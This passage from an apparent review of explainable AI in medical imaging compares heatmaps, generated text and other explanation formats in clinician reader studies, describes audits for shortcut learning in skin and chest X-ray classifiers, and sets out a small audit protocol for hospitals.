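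An expert who sees a badly placed heatmap may therefore lose confidence in a correct verdict. The study didn't test whether the map or the classifier was at fault, so we can't tell whether that loss of confidence is a mistake. It also had no independent diagnoses. The researchers used the radiographers' majority opinion as the truth, and agreement among the 12 on the examinations they all read was only fair. The results measure trust and agreement, but they can't show whether heatmaps improved accuracy.

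### Four formats for skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tested advice alone, Grad-CAM, similar images with the predicted label, and text written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here are from the preprint.

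In one experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as eczema, Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. Each physician used one format. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without the AI's help, the physicians' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time, and their top three choices included the correct disease 16.1% of the time.

Every format raised first-choice accuracy, from 17.7 points with text to 25.8 points with advice alone. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction and no explanation. But there were only about 38 physicians per format, and the 95% interval for the difference between advice alone and text runs from 20.7 points in favour of advice alone to 4.4 points in favour of text. The result gives no reason to add an explanation to improve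 accuracy, but it doesn't prove that explanations do harm.

One apparent advantage of text explanations was that physicians' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about it. Reliable confidence might matter more than a few points of accuracy to a clinician deciding when to ask for a second opinion.

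### Were the physicians really resilient?

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Their accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall, which explains the result more simply than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice. If these were as difficult as the rest, a physician working alone would have got about 0.3 of them right on average, so copying every wrong answer could lower accuracy by only about 11.5 points. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no loss, although the AI had changed their mind. Measuring resilience therefore requires counting how often readers adopt the AI's wrong answer.

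Xu and colleagues also counted participants as "deferential" if they got answers right only when the AI was right. This measure has the same problem. At 11.5% accuracy, about 74% of physicians would count as deferential even if they ignored the AI completely, because they would answer incorrectly on every image where the AI was wrong. Among people who are right 70% of the time and see two such images, about 9% would count as deferential.

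Task difficulty could distort the comparison, so the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and a larger share counted as deferential. This is better evidence that training helps, because everyone did the same task. But students who know less dermatology would also get fewer answers right unaided, which the measure can misclassify as deference.

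Primary care physicians also don't count as expert users for this task. They see skin disease regularly but lack a dermatologist's training in reading such images. They also had no patient history and could not examine the skin, so 11.5% is a poor measure of their ability in a clinic. The experiment is useful evidence about referring physicians. Wrong advice could lower accuracy much more for a dermatologist who diagnoses most lesions correctly, and we can't tell from these results whether she would resist it.

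### The contrast with lay people

Xu and colleagues' other experiment avoided a floor effect. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from moles, and 69.7% of the answers people gave without the AI were right. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. The table shows how accuracy changed after people saw the AI's output.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
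| Advice alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also hurt most when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more likely to agree with it. Compared with advice alone, text explanations gained 4.8 points when the advice was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong, so they do better on average only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. With an AI that was right 83% of the time, the average gain was 7.7 points with text and 4.8 with advice alone.

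When the AI was wrong, the text usually described real features of the mole but presented ambiguous ones as signs of cancer. An accurate description can therefore mislead someone who can't judge what the features mean. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might do less harm.

Text was the best format for lay people and the worst for physicians, but this contrast is suggestive at most because the two groups did different tasks, one with hundreds of possible answers and the other with two. It is still a reason not to test a clinician's interface on members of the public, since a team that did so here would have chosen text.

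### Advice before or after the reader's diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In half of the conditions, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing it. In the others, they saw it from the start and could reconsider after it was hidden.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment, but it may have affected how people reached their answers. Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians who saw text, it was 19 points higher. Each of the eight combinations of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so that difference amounts to three or four people. In the Columbia article, Xu describes this as automation bias visible even among physicians, which is a firm conclusion to draw from so few people.

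Other evidence conflicts with this. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found one study of display order, in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. That isn't surprising, because early advice can suggest a diagnosis the reader would never have considered, and if the AI is better than the reader, its influence raises accuracy.

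Whether readers should make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output probably depends on how much their independent opinion adds. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time loses little by seeing the AI's output first. An experienced dermatologist loses more, because her own reading is one of the few checks on the classifier. For her, it seems better to record a diagnosis first, as the requirements sheet for the invented lesion specifies. The team can then also count how often she abandons a correct diagnosis or an incorrect one, though answering twice takes her longer.

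### Different kinds of generated text

The studies above treat text as a single format, but a language model can present an explanation in several ways. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in a study of 101 US radiologists. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, the most of any readers in the larger comparisons. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short clinical description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw different outputs from GPT-4.

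The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

| GPT-4 output | Gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 2.5 points | 65% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

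Only step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain. It was also 7.2 points ahead of the plain diagnosis, the study's closest equivalent to advice alone.

But the group that saw step-by-step reasoning also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason this way made its diagnoses more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning and 95.8% accurate with the ranked list. A statistical adjustment that used all the cases still favoured the reasoning. The restricted comparison may be too strict, because it drops the cases where AI support made the most difference, but the study can't show how much of the gain came from the explanation.

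Radiologists followed wrong advice equally often with and without step-by-step reasoning, as the last column of the table shows. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' proposal that the reasoning helps radiologists spot errors, although the comparison is rough because the wrong cases differed between formats. The problem with the ranked list is clearer. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 80% of cases, even though they are used to considering several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth.

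The cases also limit what a team can conclude about image classifiers, which have no clinical description to work from. GPT-4 received one along with the images, and its reasoning in the published example relies heavily on the description.

To compare the formats, a team should generate one diagnosis per case and vary only the text around it, so that the accuracy of the diagnoses doesn't differ between groups.

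### What the wider evidence adds

Jackson and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025 and found 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI to make decisions. Most involved images or video. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected performance, compared with AI that gave none:

| Effect of explanations on performance | Studies |
|---|---|
| Improved it | 5 |
| No effect found | 6 |
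| Worsened it | 2 |

One of the two negative results is Tschandl and colleagues' comparison of retrieved images with probabilities. A count like this combines different techniques and tasks, and gives a small study the same weight as a large one. A study can also find no effect because it was too small to detect one. Still, if explanations usually produced a large improvement, the count would probably be different.

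The results are a little more consistent when studies separate right advice from wrong. Two found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept right advice, and three found that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Two others found that explaining wrong advice reduced trust in the AI, as it should. Increasing trust in general can be harmful, so Jackson and colleagues argue that developers should aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept the AI's advice only when they should.

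The effect of expertise also varied between studies. AI advice helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. In two studies, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. An expert who is more accurate than the AI has little to gain from accepting more of its suggestions, so a team should measure its own readers' unaided accuracy before deciding how prominent to make the advice.

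Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance. A radiologist who uses a tool every day may learn which of its heatmaps to ignore, or may stop looking at them, and a single session of eight or 20 cases can't show which of these happens.

### The families without a trial

The head-to-head studies tested only a few of the available formats, namely saliency masks, exemplars, boxes and generated text. The eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* adds explanations that name features and show where they are in the image.

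No study reported here tested whether expert image readers' diagnostic accuracy changed when advice came with sensitivity analysis, feature importance scores, Shapley values, decision rules or counterfactual images. The closest were Cohen and colleagues' test of counterfactual animations, which measured only confidence, and Baskerville and colleagues' PET-CT study, which included a decision tree but was too small to be conclusive.

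A team that prefers one of these techniques will have to run the comparison itself. In the invented lesion example, it could show every dermatologist the melanoma probability and also show half of them the probability with the ruler mark covered. The cases should include lesions where covering the mark changes the label and lesions where it doesn't. If the second probability works as intended, dermatologists who see it will reject more wrong melanoma labels in the first group of lesions without rejecting more correct ones in the second.

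## Audit the classifier for shortcuts with expert reviewers

In an audit, a dermatologist can study how the classifier handles a hundred or more images and look for features it shouldn't be using. This is harder in a clinic, where she sees one explanation at a time and has a patient waiting.

### Why single cases hide a shortcut

The classifier would label the invented lesion as melanoma even without its ruler mark, so a dermatologist treating that patient has little reason to worry about the mark. Relying on the mark is a danger to other patients, such as one whose lesion has a veil and a ruler mark but no irregular network.

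A shortcut may be visible in only a few of a classifier's explanations. If it is visible in 5% of them, someone who looks at three explanations has a 14% chance of seeing it, while someone who looks at 100 has a chance of over 99%. Yet *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) notes that groups developing COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays reported only one to three saliency maps.

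A single explanation can also be ambiguous. A counterfactual image might lighten the lesion, remove some hair and make the skin pinker at once, and reviewers can't tell from one image which of these changes is typical of the classifier.

The COVID-19 detectors show how much a shortcut can inflate a classifier's apparent accuracy. Many developers took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and two colleagues trained networks on similar data and on a second dataset from a single region. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

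| Training data | New X-rays from the same sources | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Positives mostly from publications and websites, negatives from one US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Positives and negatives from one region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that label left and right, and some highlighted the corners of the image. The researchers also trained a generator to make positive X-rays look negative and negative ones look positive, and it altered the same letters and the image borders.

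Accuracy fell at other hospitals in this case, but DeGrave warns that this may not always happen, because the new hospital's images can contain the same shortcut. Good accuracy at another hospital therefore doesn't remove the need for an audit.

### The audit of five skin classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. The final version appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The audit had seven steps:

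1. Obtain working copies of the classifiers. Two were phone apps, and the researchers extracted the models from the app files. The developers of some other systems refused to share theirs.
2. Train a generator for each classifier, once for dermatoscope images and once for ordinary photographs. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.
3. Generate two versions of each real image, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Comparing these with each other, instead of with the original, guards against changes that the generator makes to every image.
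4. Discard pairs that fail to get opposite labels or that contain visible flaws. The researchers used only images that passed for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 photographs.
5. Show the pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who work independently and don't know which version the classifier called malignant. They say which looks more like melanoma and describe every difference. Each dermatologist described the first 100 pairs in free text, which the researchers then grouped into a list of features for the remaining pairs.
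6. Count how often each feature differs, and in which direction. A feature counted towards melanoma if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.
7. Change one feature directly in real images and rerun the classifier.

With 192 images and five classifiers, each dermatologist had 960 pairs to review. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole review would take roughly 24 hours per person.

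### Sound features and artefacts

All five classifiers relied on a mixture of features that dermatologists use and features that they don't.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it for melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for one classifier on dermatoscope images | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma for three classifiers on dermatoscope images | Yes |
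| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Towards melanoma for some classifiers | Yes |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs | No |
| Visible skin grooves | Towards benign for two classifiers | No |
| Pinker image | Depended on the classifier | No |

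Some features in the lower half of the table may carry medical information. For example, hair and skin grooves can suggest where on the body a lesion is. But hair could also be a shortcut. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin.

To check the finding about pink images, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images and reran all five classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered the melanoma score from DeepDerm, an academic classifier, and raised the score from Scanoma, one of the phone apps. Both effects were in the same direction as in the dermatologists' counts. A change in lighting or camera settings could therefore push the two classifiers' scores in opposite directions.

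The researchers tested only colour this way, because they had no reliable method of adding or removing other features, such as a pigment network, without altering something else. The evidence for those features comes only from the generated pairs. Retraining a generator led to the same features, which is reassuring, but two versions of the same method could share a bias.

The counts don't measure how strongly a feature affects the classifier, either. They also depend on how many images the feature is relevant to, how readily the generator changes it and how easily a dermatologist notices it. A change too subtle for people to see could strongly affect the classifier and never appear in the table.

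The darker surrounding skin is the most worrying finding because, if the classifier responds to skin tone, patients with darker skin may get more false alarms. The darkening was most prominent for a classifier trained only on light skin. It is also one of the hardest findings to interpret, because reviewers can't distinguish skin tone from shadow or camera exposure in the generated images. A team would have to compare the classifier's results between patients with different skin tones.

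Agreeing with dermatologists doesn't necessarily make a classifier good. Scanoma agreed best with the two reviewers about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed more accurately. In one false alarm, the lack of skin grooves around a harmless lesion helped push Scanoma's prediction towards melanoma.

### Why explanations during diagnosis offer less protection

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would catch such shortcuts during ordinary work if the software showed them an explanation. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They were shown each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease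 had caused the patient's breathing failure.

Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps for the AI's predictions. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted bone outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

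| AI output | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better. A moderate benefit is possible, but the heatmaps didn't solve the problem. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

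The participants weren't expert users, and radiologists might have been more suspicious of a heatmap over the collarbones. The task was also hard because clinicians had to notice that the highlighted bone had nothing to do with pneumonia, guess that it stood for age, and discount the prediction, all while diagnosing the patient. Three biased cases are also very few for spotting a pattern. An auditor who saw 100 of these heatmaps side by side would probably notice that the highlighted areas were repeatedly outside the lungs, though the experiment didn't test this.

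Radiologists coped much better with a useless model in a study of brain aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a sham model as a placebo for trials. It detected none of the aneurysms in the 50 affected patients but raised false alarms about as often as a real model. Twenty-eight radiologists read scans from 300 patients.

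With the sham model, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity were each 2.6 points lower than when they worked alone. This was within the limit the researchers had set for "noninferior", but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 3.8 points worse, so the sham did a little harm. After seeing its suggestions, radiologists abandoned 44 of their 823 correct detections. With the real model, sensitivity was 20.7 points higher than with the sham.

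This result doesn't show that explanations protect radiologists, because the study didn't compare readings with and without them. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the protocol for a larger trial, describes the output as suggested aneurysms that radiologists can accept or reject. Radiologists can check a suggested aneurysm by looking at the artery, but they have no such check for a heatmap over bone, which may be why the biased models did more damage. Rejecting a few wrong suggestions is also easier than recognising that the whole model is useless.

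### Which technique suits which shortcut

Shortcuts can be objects in the image, properties of the whole image, or attributes of the patient. These ratings are judgements based on how the techniques work, because no trial has compared them directly.

| Technique | Object, such as a ruler mark | Diffuse property, such as a pink tint | Patient attribute, such as age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency masks | Good, if enough images contain the object | Poor, because the tint is everywhere | Poor, with indirect hints at best |
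| Decision rules | Good, if the feature list includes the object | Good, if software measures the tint | Fair, if the patient's record includes it |
| Similar cases | Fair, if the retrieved images share the object | Fair, if the tint is easy to see | Fair, if the display includes it |
| Counterfactual images | Good, if the generator can reproduce and remove the object | Good, if reviewers can see the change | Fair, but other features may change too |

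Experts can feasibly review heatmaps in bulk. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 images with Grad-CAM heatmaps and considered whether the model had highlighted irrelevant features. The heatmaps overlapped well with the tumours (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1). But a heatmap centred on a tumour can't show whether the network also responded to the scanner's contrast or noise.

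The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a diffuse property is to change that property. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* tested a commercial AI tool on scans of an artificial head with three aneurysms, taken at 21 radiation doses and reconstructed in two ways. The anatomy was identical in every scan, so the tool's inconsistent results must have come from differences in the imaging. Five neuroradiologists also read the scans for comparison.

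Counterfactual images help when the team doesn't yet know which property to change. They are becoming realistic enough to use in other specialties. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmologists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones.

Shortcuts based on patient attributes are the hardest to spot by eye. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes chest X-ray models that could predict a patient's sex, race and age. The models that did this most accurately tended to have the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. That suggests the models use these attributes as shortcuts, but a group can also have worse results if the training data contain too few of its members.

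A rule such as "if the patient is over 80, then pneumonia" doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, since pneumonia is more common in old age. Comparing error rates between groups is more informative and requires no explanation technique. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this approach to look for differences by sex and race across 127,118 X-rays.

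### A protocol for a small audit

A hospital auditing one skin classifier has far less work to do than DeGrave and colleagues, who audited five. The pace of review below comes from their study, and the other numbers are suggestions.

| Step | Cases and people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose images | 100 images: 25 correct melanoma labels, 25 false alarms, 25 correct benign labels and 25 missed melanomas | A sample with plenty of mistakes |
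| Generate pairs | A benign and a malignant version of each image, with replacements for failed pairs | 100 usable pairs and a count of failures |
| Add controls | 20 hand-edited pairs, each with one known difference, such as a ruler mark or a tint | The share of known differences that reviewers notice |
| Review | Two dermatologists, working separately and blinded, for about three hours each | A description of every difference |
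| Count | A third dermatologist to settle disagreements | The frequency and direction of each feature |
| Test suspicious features | 200 real images per feature, changing only that feature | The change in probability and the number of changed labels |
| Compare patient groups | About 200 confirmed melanomas per group | The difference in the share of melanomas found |

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions, so the sample includes both. Because the sample deliberately overrepresents mistakes, the counts don't show how often a feature influences predictions for the hospital's patients.

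If a feature differs in 3% of pairs, a sample of 100 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The controls show whether the reviewers would notice it. If they miss most of the tinted pairs, their failure to report a colour difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Reviewers need more evidence than a two-to-one majority to judge the direction of an effect. Suppose a ruler mark differs in 20 pairs and is stronger in the malignant version in 14 of them. That passes DeGrave and colleagues' threshold, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Fifteen out of 20 would be more convincing, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

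The sample for comparing patient groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Many hospitals won't have 200 melanomas in patients with dark skin. Those hospitals should report the uncertainty instead of treating the absence of a clear difference as proof of fairness.

A team that can't train a generator can still do much of the audit. It can review 100 saliency masks for unexpected objects, cover those objects, and shift the colour and brightness of its images. The team must be able to run the classifier on altered images, so a hospital should ask for that access before signing a contract.

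If covering the ruler mark changes the label in 10 of 200 photographs, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The hospital could crop out rulers before classification or ask the developer to retrain the classifier. A retrained classifier needs a new audit because it may rely on a different shortcut.

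## Match the technique to the clinical task

Several techniques may pass the tests and audits that rule out bad explanations, so a team still has to decide which one to show its readers. Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for that decision in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Medical Imaging*, an article in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. According to *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a summary of the article, an explanation should first be technically robust, then suit the people who will read it, and finally match the clinical task.

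### Robustness, user and task

A robust explanation makes clear whether an "important" feature is sufficient or necessary for the prediction. An opacity on a chest X-ray is sufficient for a pneumonia prediction if the prediction stays the same when only the opacity is visible, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. In the invented lesion, the veil is necessary for the melanoma label but not sufficient, because the veil alone gives a probability of only 0.40. A heatmap could show the veil in the same red in either case, so the legend has to state which meaning applies.

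Savage and colleagues suggest software that learns from feedback how much detail each clinician wants, in what style and when. One of the methods they mention, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on people's choices between two outputs. They don't think every task needs this, since a simple box may be enough for free air in the abdomen.

Training explanation software on users' preferences is risky. A dermatologist may well prefer a mask that leaves out a ruler mark even when the classifier relied on it, and the software would then learn to omit such marks. A team could reduce the risk by letting feedback change the length and timing of an explanation but not which regions or features it reports.

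For the third requirement, the framework pairs types of explanation with types of task:

| Explanation | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Location, as a box or outline | Visual search, biopsy, planning an operation | Finding the part of a lesion to sample |
| Quantities and named features | Staging, and triage by a threshold | Width of the aorta |
| Exemplars or counterfactuals | Holistic judgements from many findings | Bone age |

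Of the three requirements, robustness has the most support, because saliency techniques have repeatedly failed in experiments on classifiers. Reader studies confirm that people respond differently to the same explanation, but the summary's evidence for preference training comes from image segmentation and the accuracy of generated reports, not from diagnosis.

The advice to match the explanation to the task is based mostly on argument. The closest trial, Prinster and Mahmood's *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (2024), is a randomised comparison of boxes and prototype X-rays. It supports using boxes to find abnormalities on chest X-rays, at least when the AI's advice is right. But RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* warns that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area. The summary cites no comparison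 of readers' accuracy to support its advice on staging or bone age.

It also seems to misdescribe one result, stating that saliency maps from a sham aneurysm detector didn't worsen radiologists' performance compared with a high-performing model. In Shi and colleagues' study of such a sham, radiologists detected far fewer aneurysms with it than with the real model. Their performance was slightly worse than when they read alone.

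The journal also published a comment, Feng's *Translating Explainable Artificial Intelligence Principles Into Radiology Practice* (2026). One practical difficulty is that a task can fit two of the framework's categories. For example, diagnosing melanoma is a holistic judgement, but it also ends in a decision about whether suspicion is high enough for a biopsy. In such cases, a team has to compare each technique's drawbacks and how it fails.

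### The seven families compared

| Family | Question answered | What the team must build | What the expert must do | Typical failure | Evidence with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | Where? | Software that reads the network's gradients or reruns it on altered images | Work out what the classifier detected there | Marks the right place when the classifier used something else | Most studied, mixed results |
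| Sensitivity analysis | What if this changed? | A realistic way to cover or alter each part | Compare two probabilities | The patch itself disturbs the classifier | Very weak |
| Feature importance | How much did each feature count? | Regions or measurements with a clinical meaning | Read a ranked list | A region boundary splits a clinical sign | Very weak for images |
| Shapley value | What is each feature's share? | The same, plus many runs of the classifier | Remember that a share doesn't predict the effect of removal | Readers use it to answer "what if" | Very weak for images |
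| Decision rule | By what rule? | Images annotated for named features | Check each condition against the image | Omits a shortcut that isn't on the feature list | Very weak |
| Exemplar | Like which cases? | An archive with confirmed diagnoses, or a prototype network | Judge in what way the images are alike | The classifier and the reader see different similarities | Weak, mostly small studies |
| Counter-exemplar | What would make it different? | A search for similar cases with another label, or a generator that can alter small findings | Spot the relevant difference | Several things differ at once | Very weak, ratings rather than accuracy |

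"Very weak" means the support comes from argument, clinicians' opinions or tests on the classifier, not from measured gains in expert readers' accuracy.

Two useful formats don't fit into one row. A box from a separate detection network shows the disease but doesn't explain the classifier. Named features with outlines combine a location with a clinical term. They have the best evidence for dermatologists, although one of the two studies found no clear gain in accuracy.

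### When to combine formats

Combining formats makes sense when the output has several parts. In lung cancer staging, Savage and colleagues would show the locations of the tumour, suspicious lymph nodes and possible bone metastases, give measurements for the tumour and nodes, and name features such as invasion of the pleura (the lining of the lung). Each format supports a different part of the stage. For example, a measurement of 31 mm puts a tumour just over the 30 mm limit between two size categories, and a radiologist can remeasure the tumour.

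A single explanation format can also leave out information the reader needs. Radiologists grade prostate MRI with PI-RADS, a scoring system that relies on different types of scan for different parts of the gland. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that explanations should follow the same division. A heatmap would therefore need a label identifying which type of scan the model relied on.

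There is less reason to show two explanations of the same prediction. Kayser and colleagues found no overall gain in accuracy from adding a saliency map to a text explanation. If two techniques disagree, clinicians may also choose the one that matches their own opinion. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns against this because it introduces confirmation bias. The review recommends consulting validation data, reporting the discrepancy and making an independent judgement. The team should do most of that work before release, so that clinicians don't have to choose between conflicting explanations while seeing a patient.

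### The case for showing only the prediction

An explanation should be shown only if there is good reason to expect it to help. Most of the studies that Jackson and colleagues counted found no improvement from explanations. Explanations also take time to read and can make wrong advice more convincing. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, warn that problems at the point where radiologists interact with AI results can add to their mental workload and reduce the tool's benefits.

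A display without an explanation needs to show a calibrated probability. For example, about 90% of the lesions given a melanoma probability near 0.90 should be melanomas. A team can check this against biopsy results from its own hospital.

It can also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A deep ensemble does this by comparing several separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout reruns one network with different parts switched off at random. Suppose five networks give these melanoma probabilities for two lesions:

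| Lesion | Five probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.60, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.90 |

Averaging the five networks' predictions hides their disagreement about the second lesion. The software could flag that lesion for closer review. But if the networks learned from the same photographs, they may all rely on ruler marks and give the same wrong diagnosis with high confidence. Uncertainty estimates therefore don't replace an audit.

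A classifier used without explanations may also need stronger evidence that it performs well. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, gives this advice for poorly explainable models. The evidence could include data from outside hospitals and prospective evaluation in a setting like the one where the tool will be used. If a classifier has that evidence, showing only the prediction and its confidence is a reasonable default, though it is less satisfactory when a clinician disagrees with the prediction and has no explanation to check.

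### A second format on request

One compromise is to show the prediction and its confidence first and let the clinician open an explanation when she disagrees, which is when clinicians seem to want one most. If a radiologist disagrees with the AI on 12 of 100 X-rays and each explanation takes 30 seconds to read, she spends six minutes on explanations instead of the 50 it would take to read them all.

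GE HealthCare's *Treat AI like a resident* makes a similar case by comparing AI to an experienced trainee who gives a brief answer and expands when asked. GE HealthCare has a commercial interest in the subject, and the comparison doesn't show that this approach improves diagnoses. The specialists in Baskerville and colleagues' PET-CT study also asked for adjustable depth, but their request doesn't show that it would improve their diagnoses.

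Showing explanations only on request has two weaknesses. If the clinician and the classifier make the same mistake, she has no reason to open the explanation. And if she opens explanations only when she disagrees, each one may push her towards a diagnosis she has already rejected, perhaps correctly.

The second format should therefore be able to provide evidence against the AI's diagnosis as well as for it. The melanoma probability with the ruler mark covered can do that, but a generated paragraph justifying the predicted diagnosis usually can't. The software should also record how often clinicians open the explanation, whether they change their diagnosis, and which diagnosis proves correct.

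### Pneumothorax in an emergency department

An emergency physician needs to know quickly whether there is air around the lung and where it is. The best choice is an outline from a network trained to segment pneumothorax. Ideally, the same network also triggers the alert, for example whenever the outlined area exceeds a set size, so that the outline shows the basis for the alert. If the hospital keeps a separate classifier, the outline is a second opinion and should be labeled as one on the screen.

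A segmentation network is a better choice than a Grad-CAM heatmap for locating pneumothorax. In Arun and colleagues' tests, a trained segmentation network did this much better. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation techniques, recommends gradient-based methods like Grad-CAM for urgent diagnoses with a time limit of three seconds. But speed isn't a reason to prefer the heatmap, because a segmentation network also needs only one pass through the image.

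Neither format removes the main shortcut in pneumothorax detection. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, models have relied on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Suppose 60% of the positive test images show a drain, and the model detects 95% of those cases but only 70% of the others. Its overall sensitivity is 85%, but a new patient in the emergency department usually has no drain, so the relevant figure is 70%. The team should report sensitivity separately for images with and without drains.

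The choice of an outline over a heatmap is based on localisation tests, not on a trial in an emergency department. Gaube and colleagues found that marking the abnormality helped non-radiologists, but this trial evidence is indirect because radiologists, not a model, made the annotations.

### Melanoma or mole for a dermatologist

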